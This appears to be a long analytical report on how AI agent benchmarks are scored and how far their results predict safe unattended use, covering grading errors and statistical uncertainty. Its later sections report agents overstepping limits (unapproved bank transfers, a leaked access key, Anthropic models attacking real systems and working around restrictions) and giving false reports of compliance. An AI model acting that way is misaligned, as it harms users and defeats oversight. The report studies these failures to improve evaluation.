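A cleaner test uses only the SWE-fficiency results and changes the scoring rule. Ranking the models by how many of the 498 tasks they completed faster than the expert, instead of by harmonic mean, also swaps 11 of the 28 pairs of models. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from first to fifth, and GPT-5.2 rises from fourth to first. Keeping the harmonic mean but raising its floor to 0.5 still swaps eight pairs.

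The harmonic mean is calculated from a sum of reciprocals, in which matching the expert on a task adds 1 and a result at the floor adds 1,000. The official scores imply sums of about 2,210 for Opus 4.5 and 3,170 for second-place GPT-5, a gap smaller than the amount added by one task at the floor. For all eight models, the worst ten tasks make up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum.

A severe penalty may suit someone who cannot tolerate a single disastrous result. But the resulting ranking mainly reflects each model's few worst tasks, and a reader could easily mistake it for a ranking of typical performance.

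### How much could be chance

The swaps above come from particular sets of runs and may not recur on new tasks. When models have similar scores, the samples are often too small to tell whether a swap would recur.

Suppose two models each pass about 20% of 100 tasks, with one run per task. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so only a gap of about 11 points or more would be statistically significant. But models tend to fail the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, a gap of about 8 points would be enough.

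Most of the gaps between leaders are smaller than that. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 with several actions leads GPT-5.5 by 5.2 points on strict passes. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of that gap is 4.9 points, and a gap this size would need about 370 tasks, not 108, to be significant. GPT-5.5's 0.6-point lead on partial credit is far less certain. If credit per task has a standard deviation of 35 points, confirming that lead would take more than 25,000 tasks. The *ClawForge* figures are also less precise than figures from 362 independent tasks would be, because a generator produced the tasks from only 17 scenarios.

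Rupawalla estimated the uncertainty in *Bank-World* directly, by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and keeping each task's eight runs together. On multi-turn tasks, the 95% intervals for mean reward overlap heavily:

| Model | Mean reward, multi-turn | 95% interval | Strict pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 0.391–0.682 | 44.0% | 30.5–57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 0.387–0.631 | 36.5% | 25.0–48.5% |
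| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 0.265–0.614 | 42.5% | 25.5–59.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 0.340–0.508 | 36.5% | 27.5–45.5% |

The analysis included 24 comparisons, covering six pairs of models on two kinds of task and two scores. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the multi-turn differences was conclusive. On single-turn tasks, Sol's lead over Grok remained conclusive on both scores, and its lead over Opus remained conclusive on mean reward. The multi-turn leader on mean reward also changes when a different model judges the runs.

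The pass^8 ranking is no more certain. Sol leads Opus 20% to 8% on multi-turn tasks because it passed five tasks every time, while Opus passed two others every time. If each of those seven tasks were equally likely to go to either model, one model would get at least five of them 45% of the time.

The evidence for differences in how models fail can be stronger than the evidence for the rankings that result. Gemini's 28 nearly complete single-turn runs came from 13 different tasks, while Opus's four came from three. Gemini is therefore fairly likely to miss small requirements more often than Opus on other tasks of this kind. It is much less clear whether that would again put Gemini ahead of Opus on one score and behind on the other.

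Large differences between models remain whichever score is used. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the top five configurations are far ahead of the bottom three on both full passes and partial credit. Kimi-K2.5 is last on both *ClawForge* scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is last on SWE-fficiency under every rule in the audit. A buyer can use any of these scores to rule out weak models, but choosing between two closely ranked models near the top requires knowing which kind of failure matters, and usually more tasks than the benchmark has.

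### Reliable for which comparison?

In *AGENT EVALUATION RELIABILITY*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (October 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 wrappers. They estimated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences and how much depends on the particular tasks or wrappers. Their reliability score is 1 if all the variation that affects the ranking is lasting and 0 if none is. For fixed combinations of a model and a wrapper, it was between 0.935 and 0.994, which at first seems to suggest more stable rankings.

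But a reliability of 0.94 is calculated across the whole field, from the weakest system to the strongest, and is little evidence that systems with similar scores are ranked correctly. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each measurement has an error of 4 points. Reliability is then $15^2/(15^2 + 4^2)$, or 0.93. Yet the benchmark would put two systems whose true scores differ by 2 points in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

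Reliability was much lower for the models themselves, between 0.148 and 0.841. Many readers use leaderboards to compare models and then run the winner in a different wrapper, so this is often the figure they need. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_W$ wrappers, Hardy and colleagues calculate it as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MW}^2}{n_W} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_W}}$$

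Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models. The terms $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MW}^2$ measure how much a model's relative standing depends on the task and on the wrapper, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ terms in the denominator but not $\sigma_{MW}^2/n_W$. Most of the nine benchmarks used only two wrappers and none used more than three, so even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

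Adding more tasks therefore helps settle some uncertain rankings but does little for others. A buyer choosing between two complete agents should test both on more tasks like the buyer's own. Evaluators who want to know which underlying model is better should also try each model in several wrappers.

Hardy and colleagues used only pass-or-fail results, so their study doesn't show whether partial credit would rank models more reliably. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Even with the nine benchmarks combined, the probability that a model was truly better than its neighbour in the ranking was often close to one half.

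## How grading mistakes distort each score

Rankings also depend on the grader, and every grader sometimes rejects correct work (a false fail) or accepts wrong work (a false pass). A single mistake changes a partial-credit score only slightly, but under strict scoring, one false fail makes a perfect run count as a failure.

### Twenty-seven chances to be wrong

Suppose a grader wrongly fails correct work on 3% of criteria, and its mistakes are independent. If an agent perfectly completes a task with 27 criteria, about the average number in *OSWorld 2.0*, its partial-credit score will average 97%, but its strict pass rate will be only $0.97^{27}$, or about 44%. With four criteria, as in *APEX-Agents*, the strict pass rate would be 89%, so a grader can be accurate enough for a short checklist but not for a long one.

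False passes matter too. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the grader fails a criterion the agent met, and $\beta$ the chance that it passes one the agent missed. If these rates are the same for every criterion, an agent whose true partial-credit score is $P$ will on average receive

$$P_{\text{measured}} = (1-\alpha)P + \beta(1-P)$$

The two kinds of mistake partly cancel. With $\alpha = 3\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, a true score of 80% comes out as 79.6%. An evaluator who knows both rates can solve the equation for $P$.

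Under strict scoring, a run that truly fails $j$ of its $m$ criteria gets a full pass with probability

$$(1-\alpha)^{m-j}\,\beta^{\,j}$$

At the same error rates and with 27 criteria, the chance of being marked correct on every criterion is 44% for a perfect run, 4.5% for a run with one failure and less than 0.5% for a run with two. So on a long checklist, false fails cause most of the distortion, and scattered false passes rarely give a passing score to a run with many failures.

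If grading error rates are the same for every model, strict pass rates should still rank the models correctly on average, but the gaps between them shrink. Two agents that truly pass 20% and 15% of runs would score about 9% and 7%, and evaluators would need roughly two and a half times as many tasks to tell them apart.

### Two judges on the same banking work

*Bank-World* offers a test of this arithmetic. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all 1,600 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the same saved runs. On the single-turn tasks, the two models agreed on 97.0% of 4,648 verdicts. Each run had about six verdicts, so if their disagreements were independent, about 16% of runs would contain at least one. Yet the models agreed on whether a run was a full pass in 97.8% of runs. On the multi-turn tasks, they agreed on 96.4% of criteria and on whether a run was a full pass in 98.6% of runs.

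Many disagreements between the two judges couldn't affect the strict score. Only 339 of the 800 single-turn runs were full passes, and 399 had scored zero because the agent failed a mandatory requirement. If an agent pays out the wrong amount, for example, it fails the strict score however clear its status report is. Programs also checked many requirements first, and both judges had to accept those results.

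This explains only part of the gap. If the disagreements had been spread evenly across runs, about 16% of the full passes would have contained one, and those passes would have made up 7% of all single-turn runs. The judges disagreed about a full pass in only 2.2% of single-turn runs, so they must have disagreed less about perfect work than about flawed work, probably because flawed work leaves more to argue about.

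The two judges could agree and still both be wrong, because they read the same packets of evidence. In 780 of the 800 multi-turn runs, the packet left out part of the agent's tool record to save space, so both judges could have missed a mistake in the omitted part.

On the multi-turn tasks, the average was more sensitive to the choice of judge than the arithmetic suggests. Gemini 4 Argon's mean reward rose from 0.510 with Sol as judge to 0.571 with Opus, which put it just ahead of Opus at 0.566. Across the four models, the net gain was equivalent to full marks on about 22 runs, but the judges disagreed about whether a run fully passed in only about 11 cases. At least half of the gain must therefore have come from runs that neither judge considered a full pass. Hard gates are the likely reason, because a run gets zero if one judge fails it on a gate but may get 90% if the other judge passes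 it on that gate. Adding gates to a partial-credit score means that a single verdict can change the score greatly, much as it can under strict scoring.

### When one verdict decides the run

Disagreements between judges should distort pass rates more when most failed runs come close to passing. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 requests from researchers' real projects, each with about 16 criteria. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of failed runs missed only one or two criteria.

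Lin and colleagues had other models regrade part of the benchmark. A DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, or about one per run, DeepSeek failed a criterion that Qwen passed. The share of criteria met differed modestly, at 88% with Qwen as judge and 82% with DeepSeek. But a full pass requires meeting every criterion, so one extra fail per run is enough to turn many full passes into failures. There are no human verdicts yet, so nobody knows which judge is more accurate.

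They also compared how three judges ranked the seven models on 20 of the tasks. The average rank correlation between judges was 0.952 for partial credit and 0.903 for strict passes, where 1 means identical rankings. With seven models, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.964, so the average disagreement was equivalent to a little over one swap for partial credit and a little under three for strict passes. Lower agreement on strict passes is consistent with the arithmetic, but the evidence is weak because each model had only 21 runs in this comparison. A single changed verdict could move a model's strict pass rate by about five points and reorder close competitors.

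For *ShellBench*, the benchmark of everyday errands, Koc and colleagues asked human annotators to grade a sample of criteria without seeing the model judge's verdicts. The annotators agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. If one fail verdict in five is wrong, about one in five runs with a single fail verdict is really a full pass. A run with three fail verdicts is much less likely to be a full pass, because all three verdicts would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is 0.8% if the mistakes are independent.

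The fail verdicts on safety criteria were even less reliable. Annotators confirmed 10 of 17, compared with 81 of 84 safety passes. Seventeen verdicts are too few for a precise estimate, but anyone using such a judge to count harmful runs should check the runs before publishing the count.

The 12 overturned passes also matter for strict scoring. A typical *ShellBench* task has seven or eight criteria. If 6% of pass verdicts were wrong, independently of one another, a run with eight passes would have about a 61% chance that all eight were correct. The *Bank-World* results suggest that assuming independence overstates the problem, but the true share of undeserved full passes is unknown because people graded only single criteria.

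### Unstable judges and generous graders

A model judge can also give the same work different scores. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three copies of one piece of work, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Strict scoring would have been more consistent here, since all three copies would have failed. For an output near full marks, average accuracy is more consistent, because a small change in the judge's score can switch the strict result between pass and fail.

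Another judge gave a financial memo 0.5, even though it was the reference answer. The software that prepared documents for the judge had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge also passed criteria about charts it could not see. Adding a vision model raised the reference memo's score to 0.98 and revealed a real error in another memo, where a bar showed a loss as a gain. The reference memo would still fail under strict scoring, because 0.98 is less than a full score.

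Partial credit reduces the effect of a grading mistake only if the task has several checks to average. The grader for the ten-file checklist task in *OSWorld 2.0* makes only one comparison, so the task's partial-credit and all-correct scores are always identical. An agent that compiles the whole checklist correctly but formats it differently could get zero on both.

Other graders are far too generous. Shi and colleagues warn that when a grader mainly checks that files exist, an agent can submit a blank template or the unedited original and score over 80%. In one of their own tasks, the grader checked the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, so one correct answer earned credit three times. Strict scoring removes both advantages, as long as at least one criterion requires real work.

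### The right total and the wrong shares

A full pass is only as reliable as the checklist used to grade it. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent must divide a partnership's assets among Ava, Ben and Cora, who own 40%, 35% and 25%. The partnership has $40,000 in cash, and the partners are also receiving securities worth $19,000 in total. Ava has been assigned a $275 debt that a third party has not yet paid. The bank can't pay out the $275 yet, but it still counts as part of Ava's share.

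The assets are therefore worth $59,275. Each partner's cash payment is their percentage of this total minus what they receive in other forms:

| Amounts in dollars | Ava | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all assets | 23,710.00 | 20,746.25 | 14,818.75 | 59,275.00 |
| Minus securities | 7,000.00 | 7,200.00 | 4,800.00 | 19,000.00 |
| Minus unpaid debt | 275.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 275.00 |
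| Correct cash payment | 16,435.00 | 13,546.25 | 10,018.75 | 40,000.00 |
| Payment in the failed runs | 16,600.00 | 13,450.00 | 9,950.00 | 40,000.00 |
| Error | +165.00 | −96.25 | −68.75 | 0.00 |

Gemini made the wrong payments in all eight runs and Grok in seven of eight. The wrong amounts were the same each time and matched what an agent would pay if it left out the $275. Opus and Sol paid every partner correctly in every run.

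A grader that checked only whether $40,000 had gone out would have accepted all 32 runs. Rupawalla avoided this by checking each partner's payment. Using the weaker check in just one of the 25 tasks could have swapped second and third place. If Gemini's eight runs had counted as full passes, its strict pass rate on single-turn tasks would have risen from 38.5% to 42.5%, just ahead of Opus at 42.0%.

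### A passing score for doing nothing

The airline tasks in τ-bench had a more basic fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged success. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% overall, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

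Requiring repeated success wouldn't have exposed the problem. An agent that does nothing gets the same result on a task every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any $k$. Strict scoring didn't help either, because these tasks had no criterion that required the agent to do anything. The grader could have required a message explaining the refusal.

Benchmark tasks can also stop working after release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in the original OSWorld had broken because the live websites they used had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

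Some τ-bench tasks had the wrong answer. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop task where the policy requires an exchange to be for a different version of the product, but the answer key has the item exchanged for itself. In an airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, so the agent should pay nothing, but the key requires a $150 certificate. A wrong key is worse than a random grading error because, in every run, it fails an agent that follows the policy and passes one that breaks it.

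Princeton University left 24 airline tasks out of its main results. These tasks have faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests and past dates that make the task impossible. The highest accuracy among the university's thirteen listed agents is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. The gap between the best and worst agents also widens, from about 38 points to 51, so the faulty tasks had made the agents look more alike than they are. Some of the change could come from the removed tasks being harder, but a task with a wrong answer key can't measure difficulty properly anyway.

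### Repairs and their limits

The most direct way to find false passes is to put errors into correct work and check whether the grader fails it. Scale AI planted a wrong number in each of 38 documents, and its graders gave none of them a failing grade. Rupawalla made 141 changes to the agents' actions in correct multi-turn solutions, such as missing approvals, duplicate payments and amounts off by one cent. Program checks failed in 120 cases. The simulated bank rejected eight duplicates, and in seven other cases the remaining evidence still satisfied the checks. The other six changes affected actions that only the model judge assesses, and he didn't measure full scores for any of the 141. This kind of test covers only the mistakes that the tester thinks to include.

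Designers also need to test the grader on correct work that looks unusual. In a *Bank-World* task about returned goods, the agent can credit the customer with the amount after fees, or credit the full amount and charge the fees separately. Both leave the right balance, and the grader accepts both. A grader that required one particular list of postings would have produced false fails.

Repeated judging reduces random grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of correct criteria and evaluators take the majority of three independent verdicts, the error rate falls to about 0.26%. Perfect work on 27 criteria would then pass 93% of the time instead of 44%, at three times the judging cost. The gain is this large only if the mistakes are independent. Three judges that aren't given the charts will probably make the same mistake, and repeated judging can't correct errors in the answer key.

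Letting the judge mark a criterion as ambiguous seems to help less. *ShellBench* labels a run "unresolved" and counts it as not passing if no criterion fails but the judge finds one ambiguous. This happened in only 11 of 53,100 runs. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Even if those 40 were unusually difficult, the judge was evidently uncertain far more often than its labels showed. Disagreement between repeated verdicts is probably a better sign of uncertainty than the judge's own label.

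A tolerance threshold can let a run pass despite some false fails, without extra judging. With 27 equally weighted criteria and a pass mark of 90%, a run can miss two and still pass. At a false-fail rate of 3%, perfect work passes 95% of the time. But a run with one genuine failure passes 82% of the time, even if the grader always catches that failure. Because the threshold counts grader and agent mistakes alike, it still needs gates, each with a reliable check.

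Human audit is the only one of these remedies that can catch a mistake all the automatic graders share, but it is slow, so it matters which verdicts people review. In *ARE-bench*, the task's author checks every criterion that the agent failed in a trial run and revises the task if the failure wasn't genuine. This is a good way to find false fails, but it leaves most pass verdicts unexamined. An audit that reviews only failures tends to raise scores.

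For strict scoring, the most useful runs to audit are full passes, near misses and runs on which two judges disagree about the overall result. In *Bank-World*, the judges disagreed about the overall result on only about 29 of the 1,600 runs, few enough for one person to read. Reading them would settle the disputed results, but the auditor would also have to sample the runs on which the judges agreed, since both may have missed the same error.

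## Which score predicts safe unattended use?

Unattended use means letting an agent act without a person checking each result before it takes effect. Anyone considering it needs to predict how often the agent will do something unacceptable over many runs, and how much harm each incident will cause. Strict pass rates, partial credit, pass^k and harm scores each measure part of this risk, but there is little evidence connecting any of them to real deployments.

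### Expected loss

Suppose an agent will make $n$ unattended runs. A failure of type $h$, such as a misnamed file or a wrong payment, occurs in a share $p_h$ of runs and costs $c_h$ if nobody intervenes. Let $d_h$ be the chance that someone notices in time to respond, $r_h$ the share of the damage they can then reverse, and $k_h$ the cost of reversing it. The expected loss is

$$E[L] = n\sum_h p_h\left[c_h(1 - d_h r_h) + d_h k_h\right]$$

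An agent might misname a file in 10% of its runs, at a cost of $5 each time, and pay the wrong supplier in 0.1%, at a cost of $20,000 each time. If nobody notices the errors, then over 1,000 runs the misnamed files would cost $500 on average and the wrong payments $20,000. Fixing the file names would raise the strict pass rate by about ten points but reduce the total loss by only 2%. If a daily reconciliation caught 90% of the wrong payments, and staff recovered 80% of the money from those at a cost of $100 per recovery, the average cost of wrong payments would fall to $5,690 without any improvement in the agent.

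Some events, such as deleting a hospital's records, are unacceptable even once, so an average loss is the wrong measure for them. If each run has probability $p$ of causing such an event, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 runs.

People often rely on the agent's own account of its work to detect failures. This is a weak safeguard when failed runs end in false reports of compliance, as they did in *HANDBOOK.md*. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding-agent failures that are "confident, consistent, and silent". Such failures can do more harm than an obvious crash because the damage accumulates before anyone looks.

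### How much checking an agent needs

Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this on 750 clinical audits. The agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold go through automatically, and a clinician reviews the rest. If the agent handles a share $c$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of those right, and reviewers get a share $a_h$ of the others right, the reliability of the whole system is

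$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. In 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite its slightly higher score.

The target is low, since a system that barely meets it still gets almost one audit in four wrong. The framework also lets evaluators assume reviewers' accuracy instead of measuring it, and overestimating it makes an agent seem to need less review. With no reviewers, $c$ is 1 and reliability is the agent's own accuracy. In that case, an agent's ability to recognize when it might be wrong helps only if it can safely leave a case undone.

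### Passing the tests and passing review

Some of the best evidence on whether professionals would accept work that passes a benchmark comes from software. In METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. It passed all the human developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none ready to merge without changes.

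Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the contrast between 38% and zero is less striking than it looks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the 11 that failed. Passing the tests therefore indicated that less work remained, which is useful to someone who will finish the job.

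A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, acceptance of the AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

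The gap was similar when METR used a more lenient standard, which also counted a change as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The tests' errors were mostly false passes. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. False passes are the worse kind of error for unattended use, because the faulty change goes straight into the project.

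The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what they can do. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a newer benchmark from the AI company Cognition that measures whether maintainers would merge the work. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%, but this was on the hardest subset of tasks, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

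Even a maintainer's verdict doesn't measure the loss a change would cause. A maintainer would reject both a clumsy but correct function, which may waste a few minutes later on, and a change that breaks other code, which could take down a service.

### Few comparisons with production

METR's studies stop at the point where a person decides whether to accept the work. Few studies appear to follow agents into unattended use and compare their benchmark scores with the damage they caused. The closest ones compare scores on one test with scores on another.

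*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 149-team competition to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The correlation between teams' ranks on the public leaderboard and their ranks on hidden tasks was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for execution (13 teams). With so few teams, the true correlation for execution could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks, but they say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their case. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish that either ranking predicts harm, because the hidden tasks are also a test.

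One reason for the shortage is that people have supervised most deployed agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark. A company's failure records from such a system reflect the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers, so a low failure rate may mean that the reviewers are good at catching the agent's mistakes.

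Supervision may have loosened since then. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) cites Anthropic data on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late 2025 and early 2026. Only about one turn in a thousand is that long, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### The lowest score and no approval violations

*Bank-World* shows how much agents' success and safety can differ. On nine of its 25 multi-turn tasks, Rupawalla checked whether agents had the required approval before they moved money. The last column counts only runs in which the agent carried out a transaction that needed approval. The other columns cover all 25 tasks.

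| Model | Mean reward | Strict pass rate | pass^8 | Runs with an approval violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 8% | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 4% | 17 of 64 (27%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 20% | 13 of 63 (21%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 0% | 0 of 67 |

Grok is last or tied for last on every measure of success, yet it is the only model with no approval violations. The benchmark penalised violations by scoring all 41 runs that had one as zero. But Grok failed so often for other reasons that its average was still the lowest, and readers cannot tell from the average alone that it had no violations.

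The violations also differed in seriousness. Five of Sol's 13 were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, and in the other eight it acted without approval. Gemini acted without approval 12 times and exceeded the approved amount five times. In one run, it read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800, although only $43,650 had been approved.

Grok's clean record covers only approval violations. In a single-turn task about returned goods, it charged the customer twice for the same fees in all eight runs, and the other models did so in five to seven of theirs. In one of the audited tasks, Grok wrote in one run that the customer hadn't said how much money to keep for payroll, then moved the entire remaining $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account, which didn't count as an approval violation.

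The test may also have favoured Grok, which played the simulated bank employee in every model's runs. Rupawalla replayed 15 scripted exchanges with Sol in that role, and both simulators followed their rules. That check doesn't rule out that Grok benefited from talking to a copy of itself. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet do financial work unsupervised.

### Damage outside the checklist

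A run can meet every criterion and still do harm that no criterion covers. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore checks some tasks separately for side effects such as exposed passwords, corrupted documents and weakened security settings. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but published a secret access key along with it. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio, and filled the disk.

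In the runs covered by the benchmark's analysis, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost level on success, but Opus bypassed the normal user interface more often, on 45 of 108 tasks compared with 27 for GPT-5.5. Most of the difference came from changes to the system environment, which GPT-5.5 made on 6 tasks and Opus on 35. Some bypasses are harmless shortcuts, so these counts overstate the damage. Others are riskier, such as when an agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

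Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

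A high score would not have predicted the July incidents. Cybersecurity tests give agents credit for breaking in, so an agent that attacked the wrong target could look capable.

A harm rate can also mislead if it has the wrong denominator. These four incidents in 481 million transcripts amount to one in 120 million, but the model probably had no opportunity for such an attack in most of those transcripts. Rupawalla's count is more useful because it excludes runs in which the agent never carried out a transaction.

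### What a clean record can establish

If an agent causes harm with probability $p$ in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest harm rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest rate still compatible | Failures in 10,000 runs at that rate |
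|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 67 | 4.4% | about 440 |
| 299 | 1% | about 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The first two rows are the numbers of runs per task in *Bank-World* and Microsoft's Thinkingbox, so a perfect record on one of their tasks is weak evidence of safety on that task. The third row is Grok's record on approvals. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

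Repeating the same few tasks doesn't provide this evidence, because an agent that handles a task safely once will often do so again. Chatrath and colleagues therefore don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases. Grok's 67 runs came from only nine tasks. Although it had no violations on those nine, Grok could still be prone to violations on as many as 28% of similar tasks. Counting each run separately would lower that limit to 4.4% of runs.

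Long tasks also make large samples expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $217,000, and the evaluators would need thousands of different tasks. Supervised use is a cheaper source of evidence because staff are already checking real requests, but reviewers miss some harmful runs. If they notice only 80% of them, 2,995 apparently clean runs rule out harm rates above about 0.125%, rather than 0.1%.

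Reliability engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot show that such software fails as rarely as it must. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected estimating the combined failure rate of several versions of a program by multiplying their individual rates, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently. The same objection applies to having a second model check an agent's work.

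Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an evaluator starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After $n$ clean runs, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 299 clean runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 will be clean and a 9% chance that the next 3,000 will be. An evaluator can be more optimistic only if evidence from outside the test gives good reason to expect a low failure rate.

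### New requests and new versions

These limits apply only if future requests resemble the tested ones. Suppose an agent has 299 clean runs, but 5% of its real requests are of a kind the tests didn't include. Its failure rate on those could be as high as 100%, so the overall limit rises from 1% to about 6%. *AlphaEval* (2026), which draws 94 tasks from companies' actual requirements, gives reasons to expect such gaps. Real jobs have constraints that nobody writes down, and they change as the business does. Customers also adapt, and someone who discovers that an agent grants refunds too easily will probably ask again.

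An agent may also be allowed to run longer in real use than in a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which performance kept rising as the model processed more text, up to 50 million tokens. A test that stops earlier could miss successes and dangerous actions that come later in a run.

The agent changes too. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools, and its main benchmark ran 574 times in 52 days. A clean record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. Evaluators may reasonably apply some of that evidence to a slightly changed version, but even a small change to a prompt can have large effects. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept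 old models running because newer ones broke its workflows.

Testing on fewer questions doesn't solve this problem. The best method from She and Lin used 200 of the benchmark's 519 questions and estimated the full pass rate to within about one percentage point on average. That is accurate enough to notice a general decline, but a rise in harmful actions from 0.1% to 0.5% would be smaller than the error.

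### What each score contributes

A strict pass rate limits how often harm can occur, but the limit is useful only near 100%. If $S$ is the strict pass rate and $u$ is the share of runs that pass every criterion but still do harm, then the share of harmful runs is at most

$$(1 - S) + u$$

An agent that passes 99.9% of its runs under thorough criteria can't often do much damage. At 44%, the best multi-turn pass rate in *Bank-World*, the upper limit on how often an agent could do such damage is at least 56%, which is too high to be useful. Time horizons set at 50% or 80% success have a similar weakness. Harm that the criteria don't cover, such as the published access key, increases $u$ and can make even a high pass rate misleading.

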